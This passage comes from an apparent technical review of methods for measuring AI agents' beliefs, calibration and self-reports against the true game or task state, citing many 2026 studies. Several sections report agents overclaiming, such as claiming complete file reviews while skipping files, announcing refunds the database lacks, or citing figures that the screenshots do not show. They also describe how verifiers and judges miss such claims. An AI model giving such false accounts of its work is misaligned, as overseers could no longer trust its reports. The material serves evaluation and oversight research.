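This is the Brier score turned upside down. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

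$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$. With a true chance of 20%, a forecast of 20% earns 0.84 on average, 50% earns 0.75 and 90% earns 0.35.

In each of 120 rounds, the agent played four tasks six times each. The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt at a task with the average of the six and shifts the model towards the actions and forecasts that did better. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, each with a small extra term to regulate the spread of the forecasts, and a control that rewarded only success and a properly formatted number.

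In ALFWorld, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. The control barely changed the calibration error. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Because failed episodes last longer, only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, so almost any low confidence estimate would have been close to that share.

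The first three steps are a fairer test because long episodes don't dominate them. Always forecasting the success rate on these steps would give a Brier score of about 0.16. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157 (lower is better), so they had learned somewhat more than the success rate. Among the 10% of early steps where the agents were most confident, 56% to 66% came from successful episodes, up from 49% before training.

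Zhang, Xiong and Wu found a similar pattern with a separate program that calculates confidence from 48 features of a run, such as the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the program largely removed the overconfidence in the model's own stated confidence, reducing the calibration error from 0.656 to 0.031. It was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.614 to 0.644.

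### Foresight, difficulty and depth

High forecasts can correlate with success because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because of how far into the episode the agent is. Only the second explanation requires the agent to judge its own play. Hathidara separates these explanations by changing which steps the AUROC compares.

| What the AUROC compares | Steps used | Untrained | After training |
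|---|---|---|---|
| Any step from a success with any step from a failure | First three | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Average confidence on each task, to isolate difficulty | First three | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Successes and failures at the same task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| The same task at the same step number | All | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

A formula that ignores the agent and gives each step a lower score than the one before reaches an AUROC of 0.817 over whole episodes, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent and at most 0.799 for the trained ones. The formula works because late steps come mostly from failed episodes. On the first three steps its AUROC drops to chance, which is why Hathidara concentrates on them.

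The gain from training was mainly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail. It appeared at the first step, before the game had responded to anything, where the AUROC over all tasks rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Before training, in a test without random sampling, the agent forecast exactly 50% at this step on all 64 tasks.

Training did not detectably improve the model's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The test was weak, since only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. The training method may also be responsible. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes down every forecast for that task, including the first, so the model learns which tasks are hard without learning what a failing attempt looks like.

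Within-task forecasts improved in *TextWorld*, where AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. However, the control did just as well, with an early AUROC of 0.517 against 0.506 for the agent trained on its forecasts, so the reward for accurate forecasts may not have caused the gain.

Recognising hard tasks can still help an agent, for example in deciding which games to attempt. But an agent stuck in the middle of a game needs to know whether its current attempt is failing, and the ALFWorld training did not teach agents to tell.

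### More information about the task

A forecast can also become more accurate because the task changes, even if the forecaster stays the same. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked agents to predict their scores on scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. The agent had to find a suitable specialist model and write the code to run it. The researchers subtracted the actual score from the predicted one, then divided the result by the gap between the specialist's score and the language model's score when working alone. This is a scaled version of the bias defined earlier, so a positive value means the agent overestimated its score.

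On average, the agents overestimated their scores. The error was smaller when the prompt contained more information, and smallest when it gave a full recipe for the task. The information in the prompt also affected the actual scores more than the size of the language model or the time allowed did.

That second effect may explain the first. In the redshift task, every completed run with the recipe matched the specialist's score of 0.753, while the averages without it were below zero. An agent that always predicted it would do well would have been badly wrong without the recipe and about right with it. Similarly, an agent that always predicts it will finish a game could be wrong without a walkthrough and right with one.

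Asking agents to verify their work had little effect. The share of runs that checked the answer against reference data rose only from 19% with no such instructions to 22% with the strictest version, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format. A tool that scored the current answer on request had a much larger effect. For Qwen3.5-122B, it cut the average error from 0.093 to 0.002 on the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model. With such a tool, the agent can read its score instead of having to forecast it.

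Claude Sonnet 5, however, slightly underestimated itself on the same three tasks, with an average error of −0.016. Its individual errors may have been much larger, since overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average. The measure also leaves out the 19% of runs in the main experiments that ran out of time, so an agent that expected a good score but never finished does not count as overconfident.

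Knowing the score did not always lead to a better decision. In a fourth task, an astronomy quiz, the specialist got 67% of the questions right and the language model alone got 97%, but Wiedmann and colleagues found that agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs. With the scoring tool, Qwen3.5-122B predicted its quiz results almost exactly, but its accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.5%.

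## Agents that keep a tested record of the state

An agent's notes usually contain whatever it chose to write. Several systems from 2026 accept a belief the agent writes down only if it passes a separate check, such as a comparison with the next observation, a test by a fixed program or a second call to a model.

The extra step is needed because agents often ignore facts they have been shown. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, collected 100 cases from ALFWorld in which an agent ignored what it had just seen. In their example, an agent sees a knife on a table but keeps looking for one. The researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about the ignored fact at three points. Before the action, the model favoured neither answer. After the action but before the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer, and seeing the result changed this only slightly. When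 the researchers added the true state to the context, the model's belief became correct and the agents succeeded more often.

Four systems test the agent's beliefs. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) uses fixed code, and Luo and colleagues use a second call to the agent's own model. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) and *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) test beliefs only during training.

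| System | What the agent writes | What tests it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | A rule and a prediction | Code that compares the prediction with the observed change | During play |
| Progression of States | The state of the world and what remains to be done | A second call to the same model | During play |
| Agent-BRACE | Claims, each with a degree of certainty | A larger model that has the true state | In training |
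| ReBel | True-or-false statements about the task | The next observation that can settle them | In training |

### A prediction logged before the move

Arjmandi's system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A language model interprets changes that a program has found on the screen, proposes goals and experiments, and chooses actions. It cannot edit the record of the state. It submits proposals in a fixed vocabulary, and a program called the Executive accepts or rejects them.

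Suppose the agent suspects that clicking a blue square opens a gate.

1. The agent names the blue square. A name alone has no standing in the record.
2. The Executive finds the square in the raw observation and ties the name to it.
3. The agent clicks the square, and the Executive logs what happened.
4. The agent proposes the rule and logs a prediction that the next click will open the gate.
5. The agent clicks again.
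6. The Executive works out what changed and compares it with the prediction. If they match, the rule counts as tested. If they don't, the rule can lose its standing, but the log keeps its history.

The Executive recognises an achievement only from logged events, so an agent's claim that it has finished has no effect. The Executive would have ignored the report from the Minecraft program that announced success before checking for it.

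The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because a model that has seen the result can write a "prediction" to fit it. The method that Wang, Leong and colleagues propose is vulnerable to this problem. Their agent estimates the outcome of its last action, compares the estimate with the observation and rewrites its belief, but in their formula the new observation is already in the context when the model writes the estimate. The method still raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms from 47.6% to 49.8%, and small models trained to use it gained about 10 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. It also corrected the average belief in the 100 neglected cases, although the researchers had picked those cases because ordinary agents failed on them.

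In two other systems, the agent commits to a prediction before seeing the result. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent predicts the result of a check before running it, in a form that a program can confirm or refute. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes a program that predicts each step of a game, and the harness cancels the rest of the plan at the first wrong prediction. While the predictions are correct, play continues without the expense of another call to the model.

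Arjmandi acknowledges that a wrong rule can pass a test that doesn't distinguish it from the right one. If the gate opens on every tenth move whatever the player does, a click on the tenth move would seem to confirm that clicking opens it. The agent would have to try something for which the two rules predict different results, such as waiting without clicking.

### Losing a goal and picking the wrong object

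Arjmandi divides drift into two failures, binding drift and commitment drift. In binding drift, the agent attaches its goal to the wrong object. For example, an agent that means to unlock a door with a brass key tries an iron key, mistaking it for the brass one. In commitment drift, the agent loses the goal, so it wanders off and never returns to the door. The system counters binding drift with a list that shows every goal next to its object, and commitment drift with a plan that code stores outside the model.

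Arjmandi switched these remedies off in turn. To score an agent that has no stored plan, the Executive still computes the plan the full system would have made, but doesn't show it to the model. At each step, code records whether the agent followed this plan, took the planned action on the wrong object, or did something else.

| Version | Wrong object | Goal abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.00 | 0.00 |
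| Without the list of goals and objects | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without the stored plan | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Without either | Undefined | Undefined |

The results come from three runs of each of the first three versions on one game. One run without the stored plan produced nothing to score. With both remedies off, the agent never formed the hypotheses that the Executive uses to make a plan.

Much of the jump from 0 to 1 comes from how the test is designed. The full system gives the agent a plan to follow, while the agent without a stored plan is scored against one it has never seen. That agent could pursue a sensible goal of its own at every step and still get 1.00. The experiment shows that storing a plan in code keeps an agent on that plan, but not that the other agent forgot a goal it once had.

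The zeros for wrong objects also follow from the design, since code determines which object an action hit. An early bug in that code put 96 false entries into the record of one run and made the agent appear to drift. When several objects enclosed a click, the code credited the first on its list instead of the smallest.

None of the 52 runs completed a level, and neither did any of the baselines. The system used 15% of the calls and 38% of the tokens that the bare model used, but there is no evidence yet that its tested record helps an agent win. Arjmandi also did not compare the record with the true rules of the games. Both drift scores measure departures from a plan that the Executive derives from the record, so an agent with many wrong rules in its record could still score a perfect zero on both.

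### Dropping a rule that has stopped working

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar idea in *EvoBelief*. Their agent states each rule as a condition, an action and an expected result. It may plan with a rule only after the rule has held in separate episodes and with different objects, and the event that suggested the rule doesn't count as support. Counterexamples narrow the rule, then suspend it, and finally retire it.

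In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. While cooling bread five tasks earlier, it had formed the rule that cooling works only if the agent is standing at the open fridge, and it had since confirmed the rule on lettuce. It went to the fridge and finished in ten decisions. The same model without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, read "Nothing happens", and was still failing when it reached the limit of 50 decisions.

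The researchers tested whether an agent could recover from a false belief in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has to choose the key that opens a door. After 20 of the 40 episodes, a different key starts to work, and the agent isn't told.

| Version of the task | Learned rules, before | Learned rules, after | No learned rules, before | No learned rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 61.7% | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
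| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 78.3% | 81.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Easier control | 83.3% | 78.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |

When the old key failed, the agent stopped using its rule, experimented again and found the new key. The figure before the switch in the first row is probably low because the agent spent the early episodes on experiments. These experiments are the main drawback of the approach, because they use up some of the moves the task allows.

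Wang and colleagues also tested the agents' beliefs directly by having them predict the effects of actions in 1,500 unseen cases from each of two benchmarks. The agent with learned rules was more accurate than the other agents on both. This test measures beliefs about how the world works, but not whether an agent correctly tracks its location or what it is carrying.

An agent that keeps a tested record might still have searched for tea in Pokémon Blue, as Gemini did, because the tests apply only to rules learned during play. Where none of those rules applies, the agent relies on the model's prior knowledge.

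### Checking for contradictions and lack of progress

Progression of States (PoS), a system by Luo and colleagues, keeps a record of objects, their states and their relations, along with what the agent still has to find out and achieve. After each move, the agent drafts an update. A "Belief Sentinel", a separate call to the same model, checks the draft for internal contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with the observations. The Sentinel only advises, and the agent decides how to revise the draft.

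PoS also tries to detect "belief trapping". *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) had earlier defined a belief trap as a set of beliefs that an agent never leaves once it has entered, and in which it makes no progress on average. PoS doesn't test whether the beliefs are false. It looks for a lack of progress over the last eight updates, using a health score:

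$$H = 1 - P \times \max(S, R)$$

Here $P$ is the share of open items that stayed open throughout, $S$ is the share of updates without progress, and $R$ is how often the relevant part of the record repeats. PoS uses the larger of two values of $P$, one for things to find out and one for things to achieve. A score of 0.25 or less counts as trapped. If the only open item stays open and six of the eight updates bring no progress, the score is $1 - 1 \times 0.75 = 0.25$, even if nothing repeats.

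PoS then chooses an instruction to suit the pattern. If the agent's record has stopped changing, the agent must not repeat its last ineffective action. If it is going in circles, it must break the cycle, and if it is changing irrelevant things, it must return to the open item. In one case, an agent diagnosing a slow computer service couldn't tell whether the database or the program itself was causing the delay. At step 22, PoS told it to look for evidence that would separate the two. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent examined processor activity, and at step 27 it submitted the correct diagnosis. The case shows an agent recovering from a stall, but it doesn't show recovery from a false belief, because the agent had been undecided.

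The table gives success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks.

| Model | Full history | Best rival method | PoS | PoS without consistency checks | PoS without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

With Qwen3.7-Plus, removing either the checks or the recovery eliminated nearly all of the advantage over the best competing method, so writing down an explicit belief state helped little by itself. With GLM-5.3, the total advantage was two tasks.

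On the benchmark of computer failures, PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus used 1.8 million tokens per case, about five times as many as the agent with the full history, while accuracy rose from 24.3% to 38.8%. Luo and colleagues report only task results and didn't compare the agent's record with the true state of the ALFWorld households, so the gains don't show how many of its beliefs were true.

### A degree of certainty for every claim

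Agent-BRACE is the only one of the four whose developers measured individual beliefs against the true game state. Singh and colleagues trained two copies of a small model together. One keeps a list of claims, such as where the agent is and what it is carrying, and the other chooses actions from that list and the latest observation. Each claim has one of seven labels, from "confirmed" down to "unknown", which the researchers convert to probabilities for scoring. During training, a larger model graded the claims against the true state of the *TextWorld* game.

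The Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps of an episode. Singh and colleagues describe 0.28 as well below the chance level of 0.25, but it is above that level.

The scoring probably makes the agent look worse than it is, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. In the first few steps, 68% of claims labelled "unknown" were true. These claims have a Brier score of 0.68 at a probability of zero, but would score 0.25 at 50%, which is a more natural reading of "unknown". At least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true, and the share of claims with this label grew from 21% to 52%. That growth would lower the overall Brier score even if no label became more reliable. The same larger model assigned the rewards in training and graded the claims in this analysis, so the agent may partly have learned to write claims that this model accepts.

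With Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE completed 79.3% of games, compared with 74.0% for the same model trained to act without a written belief. Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered Agent-BRACE's rate to 65.3%. Rewarding accurate claims didn't reliably improve play. Removing the two rewards that depended on the judge lowered success from 88% to 72% on the type of game used in training and from 81% to 72% on treasure hunts, but raised it from 69% to 82% on cooking games.

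The list keeps the context nearly the same length however long the episode runs. But every step needs two model calls, and training also needs the judge.

### Rewarding beliefs that match what comes next

In ReBel, the method of Tang and colleagues, the agent writes true-or-false statements about the task before each action. Its reward is the share of checkable statements that agree with the next observation, so ReBel needs no judge. If three statements can be checked and two are right, the reward is 2/3. A statement such as "the key is in the box" may be checkable only after the agent opens the box. ReBel stores it and later credits the result to the step at which the agent made the claim. It also compares actions that agents took while holding the same beliefs, which helps separate a bad choice from a bad belief.

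Tang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each version on 128 ALFWorld tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.9% |
| With written beliefs | 78.1% |
| With comparison of actions under the same belief | 93.0% |
| With the reward for matching beliefs | 96.9% |

The reward for accurate beliefs, which gives the method its name, helped the agent complete only five more tasks. Over three training runs, the full method averaged 93.2%, almost the same as the result in the table without that reward. There is good evidence for writing beliefs down and comparing similar cases, but the benefit of rewarding accurate beliefs could be due to chance.

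Tang and colleagues also measured only task success. In one run shown in their paper, the agent put a clean mug in a coffee machine in eight steps, and after finding the mug it kept a correct record of the mug's location. But only one of the seven predictions that can be checked against a later observation fully matched. For example, the agent expected the sink to hold several items, including an apple, bread and a knife, but found a bottle and a spatula. ReBel adds no second model during play, though the agent has to write out a belief at every step.

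### When the checker shares the mistake

The Sentinel in PoS is the same model as the agent, so it may accept the same false assumption. The critic in Claude's Pokémon run did this when it agreed that Claude had already crossed Mt. Moon. In PoS, a shared mistake like this would also keep the alarm from going off, because the health score depends on open items, and "cleared Mt. Moon" would no longer be open once both calls accepted it. The test for repetition wouldn't help either, because it compares states at most four steps apart and Claude's loop through the cave took far longer. The Sentinel does catch some errors, since success fell without it, but Luo and colleagues don't report how many it missed.

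The judge in Agent-BRACE can misread the true state, but it has access to information about that state that the agent lacks. During play there is no judge, and the model that wrote a claim also decides whether a new observation contradicts it. ReBel's reward is also used only in training. Even then, it can correct only errors that an observation eventually reveals, so a false belief about a room the agent never enters would not be penalized.

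The fixed code in Arjmandi's system doesn't share the model's assumptions about the game, but the model still chooses which predictions to test. An agent that assumes the gate needs a click may never propose waiting. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) removes that choice. A program outside the model calculates the probability of each possible state by Bayes' rule, and the model sees only those probabilities and selects an action. The program needs a description, written in advance, of how actions change the game and what the player will observe in each state. The model can't detect errors in that description because it never sees the observations themselves.

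## Checking an agent's report against the true state

For most of the systems that test an agent's beliefs, the published results show how often the agent succeeded, not how many of its beliefs were true. Measuring the accuracy of those beliefs requires a fixed set of questions and a copy of the game state saved when the agent answers them.

### The procedure

1. Before the run, choose the facts to ask about, such as the score and whether the player is carrying the key. Define each one by a value in the game's own data, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
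2. Fix the steps at which to ask, for example every step in a short game or every 25th in a long one. Asking only when the agent seems lost would inflate the error rate.
3. At each of those steps, save the game state and everything in the model's context.
4. Put the questions to a copy of the conversation, then discard the copy and let the original continue.
5. Have a program compare each answer with the saved state.
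6. Label each fact as displayed, recoverable or hidden at that step.
7. Record the agent's next action alongside its answers.

The saved context shows what the model could still read at that step, which may not be the full history because the harness may have cut or summarised it. Reading the game's memory is a better way to get the true state than typing "inventory", which in some games uses up a turn and adds its reply to the agent's history. Harnesses that offer a list of choices, like Jev's, usually read the memory.

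*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a set of everyday tasks that run over several simulated weeks, also reads the true state directly instead of relying on the agent's report. Of its 7,453 scripted events, 1,483 change the world without notifying the agent, for example by marking a flight as delayed. An agent that still reports the flight as on time has reasoned correctly from its history but failed to check again. The "recoverable" label should therefore distinguish between facts the agent can work out from its history and facts it can learn only through a new query.

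Requiring an answer for every field also exposes what an agent leaves out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files, and a program checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review. In another 27.5%, its final report didn't mention the missed files, an omission that a count of false statements would not have included.

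An agent's next action needs its own score because an agent can report the state correctly and still act wrongly. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents industrial data to analyse, where an early check sometimes rules out the analysis that would normally follow. In 272 such cases, the agent reported the check's values correctly, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them (74%). The original instructions didn't say that stopping counted as finishing the task. Adding this raised one agent's share of correct decisions from 23% to 79%, but the other 12 agents stayed below 50%.

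### A five-step example

In this toy game, the player starts in a kitchen carrying nothing and can carry one object at a time. After every command, the agent answers three questions: what is the score, is the player carrying the key, and is the player carrying the lamp?

| Step | Command | What the screen shows | True state | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take key | "You take the key." Score 5 | 5 points, key | 5 points, key |
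| 2 | go north | "Hall. There is a lamp here." Score 5 | 5 points, key | 5 points, key |
| 3 | take lamp | "You put down the key and take the lamp." Score 10 | 10 points, lamp | 10 points, key and lamp |
| 4 | light lamp | "The lamp is on." Score 10 | 10 points, lamp | 10 points, key and lamp |
| 5 | go north | "Cellar. There is a locked chest here." Score 15 | 15 points, lamp | 15 points, key and lamp |

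The agent gives 15 answers and 12 are right, so its accuracy is 80%. It reports the score correctly every time, and all three errors are about the key.

Eight of the 15 facts were displayed: the five scores, the key at steps 1 and 3, and the lamp at step 3. The agent got one of these wrong (13%). The other seven were recoverable from the history, and it got two wrong (29%). All three errors were a single mistake, which the agent made at step 3, when the game had just displayed that the key was on the floor, and repeated at steps 4 and 5. The difference between the rates therefore does not mean that the agent reads well and remembers badly. A useful log includes where each error began and how long it lasted, as well as the total.

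Suppose the agent also says at step 5 that there is a 70% chance the chest holds gold, and the chest is empty. The agent can't see inside the chest, so this forecast counts towards its calibration rather than its errors about the game state.

A different way to grade the log is the reward that Singh and colleagues used to train Agent-BRACE to keep its beliefs up to date. It looks at each update:

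$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{\max(1,\,N_{\text{new}}+N_{\text{missing}})} \times \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{stale}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of new facts the agent recorded correctly, and $N_{\text{missing}}$ the number it left out or got wrong. $N_{\text{stale}}$ counts old claims that the agent kept although the new observation contradicts them, and $N_{\text{total}}$ counts all its current claims. At step 3 the agent records the new score and the lamp, misses the loss of the key and keeps one stale claim out of three, so it gets $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.44$. At step 5 the only new fact among the three fields is the score, which it gets right. Nothing on the screen contradicts the key, so the update earns a perfect 1.00 while the report is still false. The formula is good at finding the step where an error starts, but only a comparison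 with the saved state shows that the error is still there. (At step 4 none of the three fields changes, and the formula gives 0 to any report at all, so such steps are best left out.)

### Finding the cause

The comparison shows that the agent was wrong about the key, but not why. An evaluator can find out by rerunning the saved context with one thing changed. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, both the original and changed contexts need to be run several times, perhaps 20 each.

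| Change | If the report becomes correct | If it stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State the true inventory just before the question | The agent had failed to find the fact or work it out | The model disregards what it has just read |
| Show a fresh copy of the model only the latest observation | Something earlier in the context misled the agent | The model misreads the observation itself |
| Delete the agent's notes and keep the game's replies | The notes were carrying the error | The model also gets it wrong from the game's own record |

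The fresh copy sees only the current screen, so it can check only the facts displayed there. At step 4 the screen doesn't show anything about the key, so the copy should answer "unknown". This test should be used at step 3, where the mistake began. Deleting the notes is more informative at steps 4 and 5. If the report is then correct, the agent misread the reply once and afterwards relied on its own note. If the report is still wrong, the model probably misreads the same reply each time it rereads the history.

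*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports tests of this kind on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent has to move files without touching locked ones. Now and then it receives a message that a file's lock has changed. The message doesn't include whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history. A program replays the history to get the ground truth.

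Deleting an agent's notes reduced errors when the notes were out of date but increased them when the notes were still true. In ordinary decisions made without reasoning, keeping the notes cut attempts to move or delete a locked file from 5.25 to 1.50 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.00 for Qwen3.5-9B. But when a file had just become locked and the notes still listed it as unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 31 of 75 cases with the notes and 10 of 75 without them. Letting the model reason before acting reduced the 31 to 21, still about twice the number without notes. Fixing one false report by deleting notes therefore doesn't justify removing all of them.

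Giving the models the true state corrected their reports much more than their actions. With an accurate table of every file's lock, they answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, but the share of attempts that hit a locked file fell only from 49% to 32% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 16% for Qwen3.5-9B. With the model's own reasoning in place of the table, the shares were 6% and 4%. Reasoning can also cover what to do next, which a table of locks doesn't, so knowing the state doesn't explain the whole difference. In the toy game, an agent given the true state may correctly report that it has no key and still try to unlock the chest, so its next command needs checking as well as its report.

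Mouseli and Moayedi also tried numbering the events, to see whether the model was confusing a new change with an earlier one. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, numbering cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75. It made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, so a cause found in one model may not apply to another.

All these tests also change the length of the prompt, so they need a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

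### Whether asking changes play

An answer that stays in the context could change the agent's next move, and the size of the effect probably depends on what the agent has to write. Researchers removed the request for a confidence rating from *Darmok* (2026), a system that solves cryptic crosswords, and accuracy on the same clues changed by about 0.3 percentage points with both Gemini and Claude. Removing the request for an explanation as well lowered accuracy by 3.9 points with Gemini and 2.1 with Claude, although the drop with Claude could be due to chance. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no change in accuracy when the prompt stopped asking for confidence.

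Crossword clues are single questions, so nothing carries over to a later move. In a game of hidden werewolves, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports that the good side won more often when its agents had an explicit record of beliefs about the other players. The cause could be the beliefs or the different prompt. Either way, an agent that has to write out the game state at every step may play better than it normally does, in which case a researcher would not be measuring its normal play.

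Asking a copy of the conversation avoids this. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had models rate their own moods this way, and never added the question or the answer to the real conversation. Even then, a question can affect the answer it gets. Their probes measured a median shift in mood of 3.1 standard deviations after the question, and an equally large shift after a neutral question about the length of the last reply. The models were small (1 to 27 billion parameters) and a mood is not a fact about a game, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a question about the inventory could well make an agent check something it was not attending to. The answer shows what the agent can report when asked, which may be more accurate than the information it was acting on. Comparing the agent's own notes with the game state helps show how accurate that information was.

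The prompt's wording should also stay the same throughout. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge*, approving, critical and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised the models' stated confidence.

If a harness needs the reports to stay in the context, the only check is to play some episodes without them and compare win rates. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires about 390 episodes with the reports and 390 without, so a comparison of 20 games would provide very little evidence.

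### Comparing claims with screenshots

Sometimes the game state can't be read directly, for instance because the game runs on somebody else's server. Web agents pose the same problem. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for them called the Universal Verifier, which compares the agent's claims with the screenshots from the run and gives precedence to the screenshots where the two disagree.

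A language model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because when the same call wrote and graded the criteria, the model tended to fit them to whatever the agent had done. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It grades the criteria twice, once from the agent's text and actions and once with the screenshots, because a grader that can see the screen may fill in evidence for a claim the agent made up. If the two grades differ, the agent may have made a false claim. In one run, the agent reported an improvement of 6.2% from a paper, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The method takes many model calls, 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots.

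Rosset and colleagues sort claims into five categories. The examples here apply them to games.

| Category | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Failure | The screen shows 10 points and the agent reports 15 |
| Fabrication | Failure | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot |
| Omission | Failure | The agent says that no shop sells potions after visiting one of two shops |
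| Supported inference from absence | Success | The agent has seen every part of a room and says it contains no chest |
| Visual confirmation without an explicit statement | Success | The agent names the right creature without giving a reason, and the picture confirms it |

The distinction between an omission and a supported inference depends partly on whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist", which is a risky test for games. A verifier with the same background knowledge that led Gemini to look for tea in Pokémon Blue could reject a correct report that the game has none. Screenshots also can't show whether claims are true when they concern hidden facts or anything the agent could have looked up but didn't.

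The published figures compare the verifier with people on whole tasks, not on individual claims. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, Cohen's kappa between the verifier and the experts was 0.64 for whether the task had succeeded. The verifier passed 1% of the runs that the experts called failures and failed 32% of those they called successes. On another 106 runs, with outside annotators, kappa was 0.58 and the two error rates were 8% and 31%. Kappa between two annotators was 0.53 to 0.57, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

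That conclusion is too generous. They developed the verifier on the 140 runs, and the 0.58 uses labels that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. The annotators had also judged the runs without it:

| On the 106 runs | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, verifier and annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa, one annotator and another | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Successes that the verifier failed | 62% | 35% |

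The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier. After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments on success, nearly all from success to failure. One annotator reported rechecking the screenshots and finding that the verifier was right, so some of the changes corrected real oversights, but others may have been deference. The figures from before the annotators saw the verdict are the fairer test of independent agreement, and they show that the verifier agreed with annotators clearly less than the annotators agreed with each other.

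Error rates like these also distort comparisons between agents. If an agent really succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs, the verifier will report

$$(1 - 0.31)\,s + 0.08\,(1 - s)$$

The verifier scores an agent that succeeds 20% of the time at 20%, but scores one that succeeds 80% of the time at 57%. This shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 37, even though the verifier applies the same rules to both.

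### When the checker is wrong

A judge that reads only the agent's account can be misled by it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that announce a refund or booking the database doesn't contain. These false reports made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Five judge models tried to tell false successes from real ones under several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges gave more credit to runs that ended in confident language, regardless of the outcome. Smyth and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using a program to determine which files the agent opened. The judge sees only that measurement and the agent's delivered work, and decides what the agent claimed.

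Ordinary grading code can fail less visibly. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed results from two public leaderboards. On one of them, a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for an airline benchmark by 13 points. The benchmark computes a reward only when a conversation formally ends, and the general agent often stopped without triggering that ending. The grader had scored only 51% of the general agent's episodes, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Grading all of them raised the agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required looking something up, which pass as long as the agent doesn't change the database. On tasks that required changing the database, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33.

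The grader also wrote to the agent's log. It replayed the correct actions in the agent's own environment to find the correct final state, and 68% of 2,334 records list some of those actions as the agent's. In 58 records, the log shows the complete correct sequence even though the agent made no tool calls. On the other leaderboard, a newer version of the grading software failed to recognise the format of four files. It rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command still returned a number, so someone looking only at the score would not have suspected a fault. Liu's first audit missed 73 graded episodes and needed a correction.

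Each of these faults could easily occur in a check of game reports. A program might store an answer it can't parse as a false one, or log its own "inventory" command as the agent's. An update to the game might rename a variable, after which every key would read as missing. Liu's safeguards carry over directly:

- Publish the share of answers that the checker graded, and count the rest separately.
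- Mark every entry in the log with who produced it: the agent, the game or the checker.
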